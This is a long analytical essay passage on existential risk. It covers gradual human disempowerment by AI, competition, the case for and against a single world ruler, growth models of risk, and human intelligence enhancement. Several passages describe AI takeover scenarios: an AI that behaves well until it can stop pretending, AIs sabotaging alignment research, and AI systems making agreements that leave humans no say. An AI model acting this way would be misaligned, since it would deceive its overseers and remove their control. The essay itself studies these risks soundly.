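Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to build a surveillance system or a world government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers no probability and doesn't conclude that anyone should build either one. He stresses that a surveillance system would take many years to build and an international agreement might take decades, while a newly published discovery could leave only hours or days to respond.

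### Losing influence without a takeover

Bostrom's black balls mostly destroy things, but competition could also cause people to lose their influence over the future while daily life seemed to improve. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

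A café customer gets coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because someone wants the customer's work too. About 60% of US output goes to workers, a share that has changed little in a century. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't, and most of that income would stop reaching workers. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

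*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems alone. It could be hard to stop relying on AI later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI in essential infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm, and adds that people would by then have lost the skills to take over. An army that withdrew its AI systems would leave its country vulnerable to attack.

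Ideas have needed people to spread them, which has been a crude safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also wrote, selected and passed on ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

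States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Those two countries are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which gives some support to the paper's main proposal that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds.

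People also can't count on one system to correct another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens, whose taxes once funded the state, would now depend on its payments. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Limits sacrifice some of the value AI could produce, and a country that limited AI on its own would fall behind the others, which is a slower form of Bostrom's coordination problem.

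*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People often hand over decisions while keeping the power to take them back, so growing reliance on AI does not by itself show that disempowerment has begun.

### Objections and replies

The main objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique published on the Alignment Forum, concerns ownership. Even when human labour is worth nothing, someone still owns the companies and the computers, and by default the owners are human. Competition gives an owner a reason to let AI systems run a business unsupervised, but no reason to let them keep the profits. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas sell. On this view, most people could lose power, but a small human elite would probably keep it.

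It is also hard to see how the elite would lose control afterwards. A few dozen people might run the leading states and AI companies, and if their AI systems were aligned, those systems would warn them of what was coming. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish cheating later. The critique's guess is that a scenario in which technical alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. At the other extreme, Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Both figures are personal judgements.

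Kulveit had heard many such objections in conversation, and he answers some of them in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. People tell him that the state will redistribute wealth, then that democratic culture will hold the state accountable, then that some economic measure will protect the culture. He writes that each answer is reasonable alone, but that the state, the culture and the economy would all be weakening at once and for the same reason. He also doubts that advanced AI will faithfully represent ordinary individuals, because companies and governments will build it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed how those institutions work. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that ordinary people will keep their influence, but it does less to show how the elite would lose theirs, because the elite would control the companies and governments that the AI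 served.

On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite its strong starting position. So wealth doesn't guarantee power when the economy is changing fast. But the aristocrats lost to other people. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Kulveit's forum post on the paper (2025), concluded from the same case that a peaceful decline in human power might not be bad either, since few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. The section on AI rule takes up that argument.

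The Alignment Forum critique also tries to build a better version of the scenario and finds it more convincing than expected. About twenty leading AI companies compete across several regions, and their systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Using these systems brings an advantage, so people adopt beliefs that justify it. They come to think AI systems should be free to spend resources on their own pursuits, as a matter of fairness, and they prefer products that play down the danger. People who object deploy less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. The weak point is that the misalignment has to stay moderate for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. Those systems might well solve the problem, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would make this a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

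Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and provoke others to organise in reply. The expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They give reasons why resistance might fail but do not show that it would. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but conflict could as easily lead to war or an emergency government as to sensible limits on AI. Opponents would also do better to act early, while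 employers still need workers and strikes can still affect them.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If competition causes the danger, surviving one century does not remove it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. If the risk stayed the same in later centuries, which Ord did not claim, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%.

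The result depends greatly on whether the risk falls, and how fast. The table compares a constant risk with one that falls slowly (one in six, then one in seven, one in eight and so on) and one that halves every century.

| Chance of surviving | Constant risk | Slowly falling risk | Halving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 centuries | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 centuries | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
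| 20 centuries | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Indefinitely | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, the risk falls every century, but disaster is still almost certain eventually. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total, as they do if the risk halves each century. In that case, about four-fifths of the total danger falls in the first two centuries.

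These sums assume that the level of risk is known. If the risk is equally likely to be a constant one in six per century or close to zero, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 0.58. Someone unsure of the risk should therefore not simply average the possible risks and compound the result over the centuries. The next section covers some economic models that give reasons to expect growth to lower the risk over time. The view in this section gives a reason to expect the opposite, because new technologies keep arriving while the competition that makes them dangerous continues.

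### If the competitors were enhanced humans or AI systems

Enhanced humans would understand a race better than present leaders do. They might see sooner that both sides would lose, and design better treaties. But the two companies in the opening example already understood their position. Neither could prove it would keep a promise to wait, and a higher IQ would not show either company what its rival intended or was building. Smarter people would also be better at keeping a project secret. Intelligence would help most where the obstacle is misunderstanding, and much less where breaking a promise would bring a large and permanent advantage.

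AI systems might be able to make agreements binding in ways humans can't. They could let rivals inspect their code or test copies of them in many situations. Two systems could also build a third to carry out their agreement, and give it control of the relevant weapons or computers. None of this is certain to work. A system would have to show that the code it revealed was the code it was running, and that no copy existed elsewhere. Today's AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers that even their developers can't fully interpret, so an inspector might read all the code and still not know what the system would do.

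Ordinary verification could also improve. Bostrom says better surveillance might make arms-reduction treaties easier to check, though he thinks it equally plausible that stronger states would become more dangerous to one another. If AI systems did learn to bind themselves to agreements, humans would need to be parties to those agreements. AI systems that could trust each other completely, but not humans, would have a reason to settle matters among themselves, which would end the competition but leave humans with no say in the outcome.

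### A single ruler

Competition between states would end if one power controlled the world. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, a superpower would be enough if it could impose safety measures on everyone in an emergency. The ruler could be a country, a person or an AI system. Russell hoped that one group would dominate the world and expected it to grow milder with time.

Some dangers would remain under a single ruler. Preventing Type-1 attacks would still require intensive policing. Type-0 accidents might become more likely, because nobody would be independent enough to refuse to take part in a risky experiment or point out a mistake. Rivals within the government might compete to succeed the ruler. Establishing a single ruler would also be dangerous, because the prospect of permanent rule by an enemy is one of the strongest reasons to strike first.

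The new danger with a world government is lock-in. Bostrom calls such a government a potential "single point of failure" because, if a harmful ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. Today, people can compare countries, and some can move between them.

Compounding the risk over centuries gives a rough comparison of the two dangers. This comparison assumes that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction and, generously, that a single ruler would remove every other existential risk. If the risk under competition stayed at one in six per century, the ruler would be safer over ten centuries as long as the chance of permanent tyranny was below 84%. If the risk halved each century, that chance would have to be below 30%. So the case for a single ruler is strong only if competition stays about as dangerous as it is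 now, and nobody knows whether it will.

An institution with limited powers would satisfy Bostrom's argument if it could prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies. Countries could still run their own schools, courts and economies, which would preserve much of the variety that a world state might destroy. But the institution would have to be strong enough to overrule the most powerful country on the matters that country cared about most, and an institution that strong could probably extend its own powers.

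## The view that societies learn to manage dangerous technology

Writers who expect societies to cope with dangerous technology usually accept that it will cause serious trouble. They argue that people find remedies once they understand a problem, and that halting progress would leave humanity exposed to dangers it already faces.

### Problems as missing knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that if the laws of nature allow some physical change, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from bringing it about, because anything that stayed impossible no matter how much people knew would have to be ruled out by a law of nature. He concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. For example, before people learned to make fire, some must have died of cold on top of materials for a fire that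 could have saved them.

Deutsch holds that problems are soluble but inevitable, because each solution brings new problems. Nobody can foresee the solutions, since that would require knowledge that doesn't exist yet, so he distrusts long-range prophecies of doom. He recalls hearing in the 1970s that colour television could not last because its screens needed europium, a rare element. Later screens used a different technology. The same reasoning rules out prophecies of success, and he doesn't make one. He accepts that a civilisation can fail, but he would attribute the failure to not creating the necessary knowledge in time.

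A solvable problem can still kill people who solve it too late, so Deutsch's answer is to learn faster. He argues that societies that tolerate criticism find their mistakes sooner than fanatics who suppress it, so open societies should be able to stay ahead, and slowing down would give up that advantage. This argument is reasonable when enemies have to make their own discoveries, but less reassuring when they can copy published ones or when two open societies are racing each other.

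### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still have enormous effects. They distinguish between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and how people use those products. Methods can improve quickly while use spreads over decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

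Delay gives people time to find mistakes while the damage is still limited. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think most harms and benefits come from the use of AI.

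Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI, except in a few tasks where speed matters. Deutsch similarly thinks that other minds could exceed human ones only in speed and memory, which people can also extend. If so, familiar controls may be enough. Engineers can audit a system, limit its access to other systems, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when something goes wrong. A system that misread simple orders would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well only while people were testing it, but they treat this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

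The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that people can control it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that later effects will resemble those of past technologies. That is logically correct, but the essay also gives reasons to expect adoption to stay slow.

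Slow adoption doesn't help much against deliberate attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since unemployment was still below 5%, but he thought the risks from AI called for extraordinary action by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Against attackers they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

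They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. To build resilience, they would strengthen the likely targets, for example by paying people to report software flaws, testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also think restrictions can help in the short run if defenders use the time to prepare, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers fits that view.

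*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the original essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills needed for defence, those that would be useful however AI develops, and those based on the assumption that AI stays under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. In the United States, resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Their argument that societies can learn to manage AI therefore depends on ordinary government, which they say works badly. It also leaves out military AI, where rivalry is strongest and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find.

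### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries about armies more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains that he wants to speed up technology that helps people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other words.

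The plan resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on who controls the defences. Small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but when attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may never give up power. Buterin rejects the wearable surveillance tags that Bostrom described, because the authority watching everyone can itself be dangerous.

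He illustrates the idea with a hypothetical outbreak in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and an update lets pocket testers recognise the new virus. About 60% of people wear masks when the testers detect it and stay at home when infected. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak ends in two months without compulsory measures. Clean air is an unusually good example because it can't easily be used to hurt anyone. Many defensive tools are harder to restrict to defence. For example, a list of the most dangerous viruses helps the people who screen DNA orders, but it also helps anyone choosing a weapon.

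Buterin was most convinced by the objection that superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. In response, he proposes making people legally liable for harm done with AI. This would include the owners of computers that an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure their machines. If liability seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would cover either every chip or none.

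This off switch is a large concession to central control. Each of the three bodies could stop everyone, although they could not single out companies to punish. Using the switch to gain time would also require governments to agree on it before the emergency and make their own militaries accept it.

### An optimist who expects terrible inventions

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, accepts more of the case for pessimism. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he expects researchers eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against. He expects superintelligence to speed up these discoveries.

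He hopes that societies can produce more safety, much as they produce more of other things. He describes a "safety loop" in which people notice a harm and have a reason to correct it. After several crashes ruined sales of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets correct harms well when the customer suffers quickly and visibly. When the damage is slow, hard to see or falls on other people, markets do badly and societies need laws and treaties, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

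Nielsen thinks AI companies will mostly supply the safety that customers want. An obedient system is easier to sell, and sales pay for more powerful systems that may make recipes for ruin easier to find. So he thinks people could solve technical alignment and still be wiped out. He wants societies to pay for safety that markets won't supply, perhaps through taxes on dangerous AI. He also wants them to look for forms of surveillance that can't turn into tyranny, though he calls such surveillance an idea of last resort.

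Nielsen also finds "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. This is a fair warning, but the possibility that someone else has a solution is not evidence that anyone does, and Nielsen doesn't treat it as evidence. He would favour a future shared with superintelligent beings if he trusted the companies building them to put this wider safety first, but in 2024 he did not trust them to do so.

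### When growth makes the world safer

Economists have tried to work out when learning and wealth would overcome the danger. Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", when it has technology that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough for people to spend much on safety. He has since revised the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

New technology can raise the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in each period. But in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that faster progress usually makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10% over 100 years, but only about 5% if humanity gets through it in 50. The other reason is that growth makes people more willing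 to pay for safety, because an extra car or holiday means less to someone who already has plenty, and a richer future gives everyone more to lose.

A simplified version of the model shows how the second effect works. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that society keeps, after giving up the rest for safety. Then:

- Consumption is C = A·x.
- The hazard rate is δ = k·A^α·x^β, where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it.
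- The value of a little extra consumption is C^(−γ), so a higher γ means that people lose interest in more consumption sooner.

A sensible planner gives up consumption until the last bit lost is worth as much as the safety it buys. At low levels of technology the planner gives up nothing, and risk rises. Later, once the value of the future has roughly levelled off, the hazard rate changes in proportion to A^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)). It falls if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, starting from the point where risk begins to fall, the results are:

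| Technology | Share of consumption kept | Actual consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 64 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 |

If technology improves by 2% a year, it takes about a century to become eight times as powerful, so the risk halves about once a century. The previous section showed that a risk that starts at one in six and halves every century leaves a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries grew richer.

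To get this result, society has to give up fifteen-sixteenths of what it could consume by the last row of the table. People are still four times richer than at the start, but they might not feel richer. If sacrifice does little to reduce risk, or if people's desire for more barely weakens as they get richer, the total risk is no longer finite. Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and safety research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

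The newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), makes a stronger case against stopping. It notes that earlier studies treated stagnation as perfectly safe, but if a risky technology already exists, a society that stops developing keeps facing the same risk until a catastrophe occurs. The paper finds that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. Up to that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces total risk. Beyond it, society has to trade safety for consumption. This doesn't justify acceleration in general, since nobody knows whether the world is now above or below that rate. Faster growth also doesn't reduce exposure to danger that comes from the act of discovery itself, as it might with a reckless experiment.

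A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original paper, argues that rival countries may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The paper's model has one planner who weighs the whole world's future, so it leaves out the competition that Bostrom and others think makes disaster likely. Wealth could still make leaders more eager to reach an agreement, but it wouldn't give them a way to trust one another.

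### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether any period of high risk will be temporary. His paper *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris has summarised, is about the value of reducing existential risk, but it is also relevant to whether humanity can expect to become safe.

Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a one-in-six risk of extinction. The expected future is then five centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to six. If the risk is 1% per century instead, removing this century's risk raises the expected future from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is still one century. Saving the world once is therefore worth less than people tend to think if the same danger returns every century.

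The calculation changes if this century is unusually dangerous. If the risk is one in six now and 1% in every later century, removing the present danger adds about 17 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, it adds about 1,700. The view that existential risk matters vastly more than anything else therefore depends on the later risk being extremely low, and Thorstad thinks its supporters have poor reasons for expecting this.

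One argument is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but he finds that nobody has made this precise enough to support the conclusion. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would help against some disasters but probably not against engineered diseases or misaligned AI. He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument, but objects that the model links risk to consumption when technology is the more likely cause, that more work on safety might not be enough, and that real governments may not act like the model's ideal planner. Later versions of the model link risk directly to technology, which answers much of his first objection but not the other two.

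Readers of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had left out superintelligent AI, which one of them called the main reason people believe in a time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from every later threat. Another reader replied that this idea was popular in a few subcultures but severely unproven. Relying on superintelligence also changes the argument, because safety would then come more from one successful invention than from societies that keep learning.

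Thorstad's doubts are a bigger problem for a pessimist than for someone like Deutsch or Narayanan. Humanity needs the risk to fall a long way if it is high now, but if it has been low all along, ordinary learning might be enough to keep it low.

### When the first mistake is fatal

People learned from the Comet because the crashes killed only those on board. Nobody would learn anything from an error that killed everyone.

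Deutsch, following Karl Popper's philosophy of science, replies that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them, so they can reject a bad design on paper before it kills anyone. Nielsen observes that societies respond better the worse they expect a threat to be, so warnings can also drive the safety loop. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that slow adoption and strong defences keep most errors small, and small errors give warning of larger ones.

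These replies work best when small failures resemble the large one. They work less well for an AI system that behaves properly until it has enough power to stop pretending, because its good record would reassure the people it was deceiving. It is also harder to warn people. Nielsen points out that nobody can describe in advance the routes to disaster that only a superintelligence would find, since any route people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. A sceptic who asks for a concrete scenario therefore gets one that seems manageable.

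The objection shows that some steps should be treated differently from others. Trial and error works well for aircraft and hospital software, but poorly for a system that nobody could switch off if the trial went wrong. The objection doesn't show that stopping is safer, because delay could also be fatal, for example if a nuclear war or a natural pandemic happened in the meantime.

### Whether the ruler can be corrected

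Popper judged political systems by whether people could remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence, and Deutsch adopts the same test. Popper thought political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule. On this view, whether humans or AI systems govern matters less than whether someone can notice a bad decision, object to it safely and get it reversed. The dictator with obedient machines fails the test even though he is human, while an AI system that voters could overrule or replace might pass it.

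Nielsen agrees that the danger doesn't depend on whether a mind is "carbon-based or silicon-based". People who raised their own intelligence would still have to avoid discovering recipes for ruin. If AI systems wiped out humanity, their society would face the same problem and might destroy itself. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people or good AI systems are in charge. But he still prefers AI that extends human minds to AI that acts alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to remain a tool.

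People who hold this view have a reason to care whether humans or AI rule, because it affects how easily a society can correct mistakes. Engineers can test copies of an AI system and restore an earlier version, which nobody can do with a president. But a president eventually dies and depends on people who can refuse orders, while an AI system with robots might have neither limit.

Correction also depends on someone recognising the mistake. A plane crash is obvious, but Dai worries that a society that came to want the wrong things might consider itself a success. Deutsch would answer that moral ideas improve through criticism just as scientific ones do. That requires critics who can still think for themselves and have some power to act. A very persuasive AI system, or a human ruler who owned one, might leave a society without such critics.

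## The view that humans should stay in charge and become smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first superintelligent AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods, so humanity could not learn from the failure. They expect such an AI to have goals very unlike human ones and enough power to pursue them. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development, and they think the most promising way forward after that is to make some humans considerably more intelligent.

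Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters enormously whether humans or AI systems direct the future. They hope someone will eventually build a superintelligence with good values, and they want humans to stay in charge until somebody knows how. Their view is not based on loyalty to the human species for its own sake.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky cares so much about values because, as he argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009), a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless its goals are inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. Fragility of value is the claim that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything worth having. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* distinguishes this from the claim that human values are complex, meaning no short list of rules can sum them up. It compares fragility to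 dialling a phone number with nine of the ten digits right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repeating itself. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

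A small calculation shows why it matters how hard the AI optimizes. Suppose a good future needs ten things, an AI divides all resources among them, and the value of the future is the tenth root of the ten shares multiplied together, so that a future with none of one thing is worthless. Equal shares are then best. An AI whose goals cover only nine of the ten favors a division that gives the tenth nothing. If it moves halfway from equal shares to that division, only about 2% of the value is lost. The loss is about 13% if it moves nine-tenths of the way and 100% if it moves all the way.

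The result changes if the contributions of the ten things are added instead of multiplied. If each contributes the square root of its share, an AI that ignores one still loses only about 5% of the value. So the argument holds only if some human values are essential and the AI has the power and the wish to push its goals to the limit. Yudkowsky claims only that some single omissions would ruin everything. That is plausible for conscious experience, but it is harder to believe that every small difference in taste would have the same effect.

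One objection is that a superintelligence would notice that endless repetition is pointless. Yudkowsky answers that it would need a standard by which repetition was pointless, and human brains are the only place he knows of where that standard exists. An AI that wanted only paperclips would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips resulted. Another objection is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so minds without it would lose out to minds with it. He replies that an efficient mind would explore only as much as it needed to, then keep using the best option it had found. This shows that useful curiosity need not resemble human boredom, but it leaves open what competition among many AI systems would favour.

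He also answers people who think it is bigoted to insist on human values. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, but he thinks it will exist only if someone who values variety works to create it, and wanting a strange and wonderful future is itself a human preference.

Fragility alone doesn't show that AI systems will have the wrong values. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that companies "grow" AI systems through training without understanding the result, and that an AI trained to sound friendly won't be friendly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that fragility might also count against other humans, since their values differ slightly from our own. The next section discusses this.

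### The enhancement proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible, but they think humans are nowhere close to solving it and that a human researcher's confidence in a solution is weak evidence that it works. Many AI researchers hope AI systems will solve the problem. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe.

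Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell feeling close to making gold from knowing how to make it. Scientists usually get away with such mistakes because experiments correct them, though sometimes only after the older generation has died. But a few people have needed much less correction. Einstein worked out general relativity from limited evidence, long before satellite clocks showed the effects he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that humans "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might never expect an idea to work when it wouldn't. Dai, by contrast, lists overconfidence among the flaws that higher intelligence would struggle to fix.

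They prefer enhanced humans to AIs as researchers because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have much the same brain structure, emotions and basic concern for others as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would only need to be capable enough to design a superintelligence that stayed aligned, without becoming superintelligent themselves. A reader of a related forum discussion added that enhanced humans would certainly be conscious. If a non-conscious AI replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything of value, which is the outcome in Yudkowsky's third example.

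The claim that humans are "pre-aligned" is about what people are usually like. Every dictator had a human brain, and ordinary human motives can support terrible policies. Von Neumann himself favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The claim is most convincing as a comparison with AI, since even a bad human ruler normally wants some people to live and enjoy themselves.

The enhancement is also modest only compared with superintelligence, since going a step or two beyond von Neumann would mean producing people more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work in practice, though they have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches. They recommend investing in several alternatives to AI at once.

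The plan requires AI development to stop, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and a race would not give them that time. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore asks people who dislike human enhancement to support a shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards.

### Why smarter people might reduce the danger

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to human enhancement, examines whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make a catastrophe from AI less likely. The first reason he gives for thinking it would is that Yudkowsky and most other people whose thinking he trusts on the subject favour it. The second is a version of Bostrom's reversal test. He thinks making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence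 were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help.

He says this isn't really a proof, and the first step is open to question. A less intelligent species would have more trouble controlling AI but would also take longer to invent it. The present level of human intelligence could also be special, because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are.

His stronger argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but it takes a surgeon to help the patient. Persson and Savulescu also start from the idea that harm is easier than help, but they conclude that technology has outgrown human morality, while Benson-Tilsen concludes that people need more good ideas. Someone trying to build a powerful AI without caring about safety can fail many times and learn from each attempt. Building a safe one may allow only one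 attempt, so its builders have to rely on theory, where exceptional minds help most.

Smarter people might also have less reason to build dangerous AI. AI companies promise medical cures and material abundance, but millions of human geniuses could supply much of that without those risks. A richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. If everyone had access to enhancement, the cautious majority would be better able to restrain a reckless minority.

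Some of the enhanced people would work at AI companies, but Benson-Tilsen thinks this could be an improvement. Most people running AI projects don't want to die, and a more intelligent researcher may find it easier to take an abstract danger seriously. He compares the danger to a needle just used on someone with HIV. Nobody can see the virus, but anyone who understands infection would recoil from the needle. AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed.

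### Why they might increase it

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of for expecting human intelligence amplification (HIA) to increase existential risk. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some give him pause. He assumes that unaligned artificial general intelligence would kill everyone and that alignment is extremely hard. The objection that HIA would speed up AI research matters much less to someone who rejects those assumptions.

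The objections start from the premise that enhancement would be open to everyone. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone could restrict it to morally good people, and he thinks it would be wrong to try. The most feasible methods are genetic, and parents already use related methods to reduce disease in their children, so the public would have a strong claim to them. Supporters therefore can't assume that the extra intelligence will be used for safety.

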